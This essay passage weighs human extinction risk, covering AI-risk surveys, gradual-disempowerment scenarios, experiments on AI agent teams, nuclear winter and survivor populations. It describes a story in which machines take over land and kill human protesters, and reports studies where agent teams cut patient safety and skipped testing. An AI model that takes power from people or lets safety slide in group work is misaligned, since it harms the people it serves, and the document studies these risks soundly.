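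People who speak out may not be typical of the field. The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, was about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5 percent and the mean, raised by a minority with high estimates, was 16.2 percent. Because the question combined these outcomes, it is unclear how much of the 5 percent was for extinction.

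Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Someone picturing a war with machines and someone picturing an overheated planet would be estimating different things. According to AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on how the survey works, the results of a 2024 repeat were still to come.

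Newer surveys cover other topics. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public debate, which they say a few powerful voices dominate, reflects researchers' opinions. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting human extinction.

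Figures from forecasting platforms and panels are lower, or cover milder outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives figures from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that included AI experts about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

| Source of the figure | Outcome | Probability |
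|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023, median | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI | 5% |
| Metaculus, mean, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | about 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |
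| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | about 10% |

Hubinger's probability that everyone will die within a decade is at least as high as the probability the institute's median expert gives, even assuming rapid progress, to a tenth of humanity dying by 2100. Different definitions can't explain this disagreement, because the outcome Hubinger predicts is far worse and has much less time to happen.

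People may disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. They may be underrating a danger they have not studied. But people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to study it, so the fact that worried people know the arguments better does not show that they are right.

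## The view that extinction could follow from many ordinary decisions

A group can destroy something that none of its members wants to lose. If every fishing crew catches a little more each year to keep up with its rivals, the fish may disappear, even though every crew wants them to last. Some researchers think humanity could end in a similar way. Firms and governments would gradually hand work and decisions to machines, each to keep up with its competitors, until the economy no longer supported human life. This could happen without a single disastrous accident, anyone hostile to people, or a powerful AI that seized resources for itself.

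### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this kind of danger structural risk. The technology works as designed and nobody abuses it, but it changes people's incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added this category to the two that analysts had mostly used: accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do wrong.

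People who hold this view cite the European railways before the First World War as a historical example. The trains ran as intended, but the timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. Some scholars think this helped to cause the war and widen it, though others dispute how much it mattered.

When a risk is structural, changing one person's behaviour would leave it about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They apply this idea to the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because frequent stops would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief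 executive.

One worry about the term "structural" is that it understates people's responsibility. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked that the term suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse. Structural harm that people can foresee is usually a side effect, not an accident, as when an executive knows that competition is making a product dangerous and sells it anyway.

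### A story that ends in famine

Critch and Tsimerman give the most complete account of how ordinary decisions could kill almost everyone. Their story starts in 2026, so readers can already compare its first steps with actual events.

| When | What happens in the story | Compared with late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2026 | Language models handle much business correspondence, and customers who reach a human ask for a machine | Businesses do use the models this way; the customers' preference is conjecture |
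| From 2027 | Humanoid robots become common assistants and make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities | Developers are improving such robots, but they are far from common |
| 2028–2029 | People befriend robots, and some places give them legal rights; politicians promise to follow an AI's advice | People already form attachments to AI; the legal and political changes are conjecture |
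| 2030 | Robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all paid work; humans become a minority of consumers and voters | AI is automating some tasks; the rest is conjecture |
| After 2030 | Solar panels and machine infrastructure replace crops, and pollution that harms only living things increases | Solar farms occupy some farmland; the scale is conjecture |
| A few years later | Most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects | Conjecture |

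The timeline is the easiest part to doubt, since robots go from rare to dominant in about three years. A slower version would follow the same logic but give people more time to object.

Robot voters matter more because, as long as only humans had the vote, they could use it to protect farmland however poor they became. In the story, humans lose this safeguard when robots are given the vote and eventually outnumber them.

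How much farmland is converted to other uses depends on prices. A hectare of solar panels can already bring in more than ten times as much revenue as a hectare of wheat, though it costs far more to set up. Farmers still grow wheat partly because demand for electricity is limited. Panels on all the world's cropland would generate roughly 40 times as much electricity as the world now uses, so demand would have to grow about that much before they covered every field, even if nobody built panels in deserts or on roofs. That growth would take about 130 years if demand doubled every 25 years, but just over five if it doubled every year, and famine would begin well before the last field disappeared.

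### Is the famine unintentional?

Critch and Tsimerman write that nobody in the story has the goal of killing humans. Yet when some people use violence to try to regain political control, machines intentionally kill them "as pests".

Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, an omnicide is intentional if an intent to kill some people led to the other deaths. Whether this one counts as intentional therefore depends on whether killing the protesters helped cause the famine. It arguably did if the protesters might have won back the farmland. If they had no chance, people would have starved anyway, and the killings were a separate crime.

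The story would still work if machines arrested the protesters and left the fields covered in panels. But it probably needs force of some kind, because hungry people would try to take land back. "Unintentional" is a fair description of the starvation, but not of everything in the story. Even the starvation isn't an accident, since many people in the story accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress.

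No one seeks extinction in either case. If the story left no survivors, it would be a counterexample to the claim that extinction requires someone to aim at it. But it ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans", so it stops short of extinction.

### Why institutions look after people

A government would not normally let its citizens starve. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this is partly because it needs them. People control institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't run without them. That influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

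Companies need workers and customers. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. These needs give even harsh rulers reasons to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content.

Those reasons would weaken if AI did the work, paid the taxes and guarded the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue. Such governments depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them.

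Competition makes it hard for anyone to opt out of automation. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps them in charge may fall behind its rivals militarily. Companies that grow rich from automation can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour.

Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This could happen without any AI rebelling, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

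Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that feed them.

Whether people could afford food would depend on prices as well as on their share of income. Suppose the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share fell to 2 percent. People's total income would be twice today's, and at today's prices they would eat well. If competition for land made food ten times as expensive, that income would buy only a fifth as much food as people's income buys today. A falling human share of the economy is therefore a sign of lost influence, but not necessarily of approaching famine.

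Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, but they explain how people would lose influence in far more detail than how they would die. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and describes displaced workers who can't afford to survive. It builds on an existing account of gradual disempowerment, so it adds little independent support.

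Critch is much more confident. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 percent chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth in a way that led to extinction. He thought the last humans would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. He listed pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as the causes, so his estimate covers more than peaceful economic decisions.

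### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive risk is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends or permanently cripples humanity. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

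Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos and propaganda have destroyed public trust. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

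The scenario shows how familiar problems could make one another worse, but it is an imperfect example of extinction through ordinary decisions. Someone plans the cyberattack, even if they don't want humanity to die out. The scenario also ends with a possible irreversible collapse, which would leave survivors.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread to every country, but a weaker reason to think it would kill everyone, because the people who depend least on those connections would lose the least when they broke.

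### What would have to fail

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an AI catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm. But they insist that each step between a first fault and extinction needs its own argument. In their outline, a dangerous process has serious effects, the effects spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail. A catastrophe then overwhelms civilisation, and people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need to survive. The steps may overlap, but evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

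The early steps of the famine story are fairly plausible because automation is spreading. For people to starve, welfare payments would have to fail, voters and soldiers would have to be unable to change course, and there would have to be no one willing to grow food at a price people could pay. For humanity to die out, people who grow their own food would also have to lose their land or have it poisoned. Critch and Tsimerman narrate most of these failures without arguing that they are likely. This is reasonable in a story written for people who ask "But how?", but it leaves the probability open.

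Sienicki and Sienicki outline a separate path for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to die. People hand over important decisions, lose their influence, and then lose any realistic way to get it back.

They also separate permanent losses that follow a catastrophe from those that don't. For extinction, this gives

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe) + P(extinction without a catastrophe)

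The 2022 forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If hunger reduced the population by 2 percent a year, the decline would never meet that definition, even if it continued until fewer than 5,000 people were left. But reaching that point would take about 700 years, which would give people centuries to respond.

### Experiments on teams of AI agents

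Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems that behave well alone can behave badly as a group, which is one small part of the argument. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied 12 tasks and found that teams of AI agents could behave less ethically than single agents, even though developers had trained the underlying models to behave ethically.

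Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026). In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

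Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Greater capability therefore did not consistently make teams safer or more dangerous.

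Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole thing or fix any harm they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, although they explained the news results less well. Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program.

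*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents working for different people, which is closer to an economy. In 77 scenarios, the agents shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The study compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

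| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Software changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams also had more idle members. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. But better instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' success rate to 95 percent, higher than the single agent's.

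Some groups use too little of a shared resource, rather than too much as the fishing crews do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found this in groups of nine agents.

These experiments are very far from human extinction. The patients were simulated, the tasks were short, and no agent controlled land or food. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The results support the general point that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such failures could build up for years without anyone correcting them.

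The remedies are encouraging, but nobody can appoint a safety lead for the world economy as an experimenter can for an experiment. Paliskara and colleagues make a similar point about systems that arise on their own. The nearest equivalents to a safety lead are governments and treaties, which competing countries would have to agree to.

### Would people stop it?

A decline that takes years gives people time to notice. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it. He thinks they portray people as passively watching while they lose control of society.

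People would probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently, because Europe, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. These differences matter for extinction because a single country could keep humanity alive if it protected its farmland and could defend itself.

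Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but think automation would weaken it. A strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and an AI-run security service might stop a revolt before it began. The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička, who acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Later generations of workers won better conditions partly because employers needed their labour and governments needed their votes and military service.

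People have the most power to stop the process early on, when the danger is least obvious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rival countries agreed on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol before the dangers had run their course, which gives some grounds for hope. But countries would probably lose much more by giving up AI than they did by giving up CFCs.

### Losing power without dying

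People could also lose all their influence and still survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed" by systems they neither understand nor control.

Rentier states also show that a government can depend little on its citizens without starving them. Several Gulf monarchies collect little tax from their citizens but give them generous benefits. These governments still need some loyalty, however, which a fully automated state might not.

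Feeding people would also become cheap relative to world output. At $2 a day each, food for everyone alive today would cost about $6 trillion a year, or around 5 percent of world output. If the economy grew tenfold and food prices stayed the same, it would cost about half a percent. Somebody would still have to choose to pay, and competition for land could raise the price. But even a modest tax or a little charity might be enough, so anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why nobody with control over resources would pay for the food.

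Finally, some communities grow, catch or gather most of their own food, so losing wages or supermarkets would not starve them. They would be in danger if companies or governments took their land, or if industrial pollution made it unusable. To kill them as well, the machine economy would have to expand into almost every habitable place, much as a single AI's industry does in Soares's argument.

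## Whether dispersal and adaptability would leave survivors

The claim that extinction would require deliberate pursuit depends on some people surviving every disaster that isn't meant to kill everyone. The usual candidates are islanders, desert herders and subsistence farmers, who live far from likely targets and already feed themselves. They would probably survive a war fought elsewhere, but it is less clear that they would survive a sudden change in the climate or a second disaster set off by the first.

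### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that most dangers never come close to causing extinction because prevention, response or resilience stops them. Prevention usually works because people avoid or discourage whatever hurts them, and resilience is strong because some people go months without outside contact or have several years' food in store. A danger has to get past all three defences, so

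P(extinction) = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If *c* were 20 percent, *g* 25 percent and *e* 1 percent, the chance of extinction would be 0.05 percent. Halving any of the three would halve the result.

Adaptability mostly lowers *g* and *e*. People lower *g* when they close borders during an epidemic or plant different crops after a bad harvest. Such responses work less well against a danger that looks harmless at first, spreads within hours, unfolds over generations or destroys the trust that people need to cooperate. Nuclear war leaves little room for a response, because a few people can start one and there are few later chances to stop it. Survival would then depend mainly on *e*, which dispersal affects. The superforecasters'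 median forecasts in 2022 implied an *e* of about 2 percent for nuclear weapons.

### What a nuclear winter would do

The severity of a nuclear winter would depend largely on how high the soot from burning cities rose. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Above about 12 kilometres there is little rain, and sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher, so it can spread around the world and stay up for years.

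According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, temperatures fall almost 10°C below normal after two or three years in severe simulations of nuclear war. Sunlight at the surface drops by around 75 percent and rainfall by about 58 percent. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues put similar simulated climates into models of crops, livestock and fisheries, and estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger, and more than 2 billion after a large one between India and Pakistan.

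The main challenge comes from *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory. It simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan, including how the fires grew and the smoke rose. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed low enough for rain to remove.

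When the researchers put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere, their climate model produced much the same cooling as the earlier studies. So the two camps largely agree about what soot would do once it was high up. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), they disagree about how much soot there would be and what kind of fire would follow an attack on a crowded city.

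A third team, based at another US weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a model of the global climate in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). ZME Science reported that the climate effects depended on what burned, because dense city centres hold far more fuel than suburbs.

| War | Study | Soot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
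| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | Xia and colleagues | 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere | About 250 million people without food after two years |
| The same | Reisner and colleagues | 3.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it low down | Slight cooling for up to five years, no nuclear winter |
| The same | *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* | Depends on what burns | Cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense cities burn, little or none if suburbs do |
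| United States and Russia, 4,400 larger warheads | Xia and colleagues | 150 million tonnes high in the atmosphere | More than 5 billion deaths |

The Los Alamos team did not model the war in the last row, so its result does not apply to that war. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, adds that outsiders cannot easily get the team's data and code to check its work. But Jehn notes that a few researchers did most of the work on the other side, often using the same underlying simulations, and that critics find their assumptions too pessimistic. Estimates of how much modern cities would burn range from too little to cause a nuclear winter to enough to guarantee one.

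Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists mostly expect severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories benefit from a strategy that a nuclear winter would undermine. That is a good reason to examine their assumptions closely, though it doesn't make them wrong. The Livermore study also fits this pattern poorly, since a weapons laboratory found that burning dense cities would cause substantial cooling.

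The most thorough recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the disagreement. Requested by the US Congress, it ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. The committee found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the harvest, and it recommended that modelling teams run the same scenarios and compare results. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues assumed, because the committee expects countries to hold back about half their weapons. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

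In the worst case that Xia and colleagues modeled, around a billion people are still alive after two years, out of a 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. They assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt very little. Rivers and colleagues assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation, and concluded in 2024 that the world might prevent most or even all of the famine deaths.

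The outcome could also be worse than the models predict. Jehn reports that shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could cut harvests by up to 70 percent, partly in addition to the losses from cold and darkness. Most of the climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, and there is little modern research on what would happen to ecosystems. These gaps may explain why RAND's own publications sound so different. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) states that "severe ecological damage could result in human extinction" after a nuclear war. Alvin Moon worked on the nuclear part of that assessment and a year later co-wrote the RAND report that found extinction by nuclear weapons implausible. Neither statement is supported by a simulation that ends in human extinction, and the two don't quite contradict each other, because "could" claims only that extinction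 is possible.

### Islands and stored food

The cold would be more severe in some places than in others. All the targets in the National Academies' scenarios lie in the Northern Hemisphere, and the committee expects milder effects near the equator. Islands would cool less because oceans lose heat slowly. Volcanic winters may also be uneven. According to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, ice cores suggest that about 60 percent of large eruptions happened in the Northern Hemisphere.

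In 2023 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study disaster risk in New Zealand, compared 38 island countries as refuges from a disaster that blocks sunlight. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites modelling that suggests New Zealand might cool by up to 5°C and lose between 8 and 61 percent of its crop yields. With 3°C of cooling, wheat in the Canterbury region would ripen about 40 days late, and grain further south might not ripen at all. But New Zealand normally exports far more food than its five million people eat, so it could lose more than half its harvest and still avoid widespread starvation.

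Keeping modern farms running would be harder. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions would cope best with global disasters, warns that islands can quickly run short of fuel and medicines they don't make themselves. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022. The review favours large islands over small ones, which are more exposed to tsunamis and rising seas and often have economies too small to support themselves. These are serious obstacles to preserving a rich country, but much less so to the survival of a few thousand people who can farm by hand.

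Survivors could fish for food, but a nuclear war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air would cut the world's marine catch by about 30 percent, according to research that the National Academies reviewed. If hungry countries fished already depleted stocks harder, the decline could eventually reach 70 percent.

Some foods need little sunlight or tolerate cold. Researchers have studied farming seaweed, building simple greenhouses, moving hardy crops towards the equator, and producing protein from microbes in industrial tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* combined such low-cost foods into possible diets and found no life-threatening deficiencies if producers expanded supply quickly. Jehn finds nothing in physics or current technology that would stop humanity from feeding itself through a nuclear winter. Political failures are more likely. When rice prices rose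 in 2007 and 2008, exporting countries banned exports to protect their own people, and a nuclear war would give governments a far stronger motive to do the same.

Preventing extinction, however, would take far less food than feeding billions of people. One person needs roughly 225 kilograms of grain a year, so 5,000 people could live for ten years on about 11,000 tonnes, which would fit in one small cargo ship. The world usually has around 900 million tonnes of cereals in storage, about 80,000 times as much. Survivors would also need other nutrients, and would have to keep the grain dry and stop desperate neighbours from taking it. But a food shortage that killed most of humanity could still leave more than enough for a small group that kept its share.

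### When the same failure reaches every group

The more separate groups there are, the safer humanity seems. Suppose that a disaster leaves 100 isolated groups and that each has a 5 percent chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. If one shared cause decides the fate of them all, such as whether sunlight returns before their food runs out, the chance that every group dies is 95 percent.

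If 100 groups each have a 5% chance of surviving a disaster, five survive on average, whether their fates are independent or shared. The number is usually close to five if their fates are independent, but if they share one fate, either all 100 survive or none do. A forecast of how many people a disaster would kill is therefore a poor guide to the chance of extinction unless the forecaster also knows how closely the groups' fates are linked.

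Even a small chance of a shared cause can dominate the result. If there were a 10 percent chance that one cause would decide everything and a 90 percent chance that the groups would fail independently, the overall chance of extinction would be

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.006 ≈ 0.10

Having 200 groups instead of 100 would almost eliminate the second term but would reduce the total only from about 10 percent to 9.5 percent. The number of remote communities is therefore weaker evidence for survival than it seems, because dispersal protects people only to the extent that their groups fail independently.

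Whether they do depends on how a disaster would reach the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe five ways this could happen.

| How humanity ends | Example | Must someone seek out survivors? | Would distance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is everywhere people could live | A toxin throughout the atmosphere | No | No |
| People carry the danger with them | A deadly disease with a long incubation period | No | Yes, if a group is already cut off |
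| An actor tries to reach everyone | A hostile group or AI | Yes | It depends on the actor's abilities |
| The environment stops supporting people | Many years without harvests | No | Only if conditions stay better somewhere |
| Society loses an ability it needs | Collapse, followed by a disaster that an advanced society could have averted | No | Partly |

They set aside the possibility that a danger outside these categories happens to hit everybody, because people would have to be "extraordinarily unlucky". This supports the view that extinction needs an actor, at least for disasters that strike one place after another. But only one of their five routes involves anyone looking for survivors, so their scheme doesn't support that view as a general rule.

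In a nuclear winter, the dangers facing different communities would be partly shared and partly independent. The same soot would darken the whole planet, but a grain farmer in Canada would lose far more than someone who fished and grew root crops near the equator. Differences in how people live could therefore matter as much to survival as how far apart they are. Ten fishing villages on different coasts might all starve if the fish disappeared, while a single inland village with goats survived.

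### How few people could recover

A group that survives the disaster also has to be large enough to last. There is no sharp biological threshold for this, either at the forecasting tournament's 5,000 or at any other number.

One problem is inbreeding. Very small populations lose genetic variety, which makes inherited diseases more common and leaves fewer ways to adapt. If *N* people have children and the population stays the same size, the share of its original genetic variety that remains after *t* generations is about

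(1 − 1/(2*N*))ᵗ

After ten generations, or roughly 250 years, 50 breeding people would have about 90 percent of the genetic variety they began with, and 500 would have about 99 percent. Conservation biologists have long used 50 as a rough minimum for the short term and 500 for the long term. These figures count only people who contribute children about equally, so the whole community would have to be considerably larger. If it grew quickly, though, it would soon stop losing much variety.

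Bad luck is the more immediate danger, since one failed harvest or a run of deaths in childbirth could wipe out a group of a few dozen people. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues combined estimates for 212 species of the population needed for a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, and found a median of 4,169. Other ecologists objected that the estimates varied far too much for any single number to be a useful guide. Wild animals are also an imperfect comparison for people, who can store grain, nurse the sick and plan marriages.

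Some human groups have survived at much smaller sizes. In 1790 fewer than 30 people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and a group of Polynesians, settled on Pitcairn, a remote island in the Pacific. Within about ten years, murder, accidents and illness had left only one adult man, along with the women and children. By 1856 there were almost 200 islanders. But it would be a mistake to generalise only from groups that survived, since an earlier Polynesian community on Pitcairn had disappeared before the mutineers arrived.

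In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues used the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate how many ancestors humanity had at different times. They concluded that the number of breeding individuals fell to about 1,280 around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. If they are right, our ancestors survived for thousands of generations with very few breeding individuals and without farming, writing or medicine.

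Other geneticists doubt that this population crash happened. In 2025 Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song argued that it was probably a statistical artefact, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula separately found the evidence insufficient. Even if the estimate is right, it counts only the ancestors of people alive now. Other human populations might have lived at the same time and left no descendants. The better-known theory that the eruption of the Toba volcano in Indonesia nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago has also lost support. Sediment from Lake Malawi in East Africa shows no sign of the severe cold that the theory requires.

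The bottleneck evidence is therefore too weak to prove either that people can recover from near-extinction or that natural causes have ever brought them that close. Pitcairn and other small founding groups are better evidence that a few dozen people can recover, though nobody knows how often they would. A few thousand people with seeds, tools and tolerable weather would probably have a good chance of recovering.

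### What a long record of survival is worth

Humans have survived many natural disasters. Willis and colleagues estimate that the largest class of volcanic eruption happens about once in 15,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the species has probably lived through about a dozen of these eruptions, most of them when there were far fewer people than today.

In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall turned this record into a limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the chance of extinction in any year is μ, the chance of surviving *T* years is

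(1 − μ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−μ*T*)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, it would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. Such a high risk is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with the record. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 10 percent, so the true risk is probably lower still.

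The genus *Homo*, which includes *Homo sapiens* and its extinct relatives, has existed for around two million years. The same reasoning applied to that period gives a risk probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. This tighter limit holds only if the survival of any human species counts as survival, although several, including the Neanderthals, died out.

Tegmark and Bostrom's objection about colliders also applies here, because only survivors can do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this was unlikely to change their limits much. The limits also roughly match how long other mammal species last and how often mass extinctions occur.

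Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute raised a different objection in 2023. The record covers natural hazards that struck hunter-gatherers and early farmers, but modern societies are fragile in ways theirs were not. An eruption that did little harm to a band of hunters might now interrupt the trade and electricity that billions of people depend on.

This is only partly convincing as a criticism of the limit on extinction. People who hunt, herd or farm for themselves probably outnumber the entire human population of 50,000 years ago, and they would lose relatively little if container shipping stopped. Losing electricity cannot make humanity more vulnerable than it was before electricity, unless modern society has also created new dangers that it must keep under control. Early humans never had to survive, for example, the failure of a machine that was holding down the planet's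 temperature. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their limits offer no guarantee against risks that people create.

### When one disaster sets off another

RAND's 2025 report acknowledged that a later natural disaster might kill all the survivors of a collapse, especially if they recovered slowly. But even a recovery lasting 5,000 years would carry only about a 28 percent chance of one of the largest volcanic eruptions, and people have survived eruptions of that size before.

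One disaster can cause another, so the two don't have to coincide by chance. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, describe a case involving solar geoengineering, in which aircraft or other equipment would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Nobody does this on a large scale today, but it would be cheap, at as little as several billion dollars a year by the estimate they cite, and countries could probably have a scheme running in about ten years.

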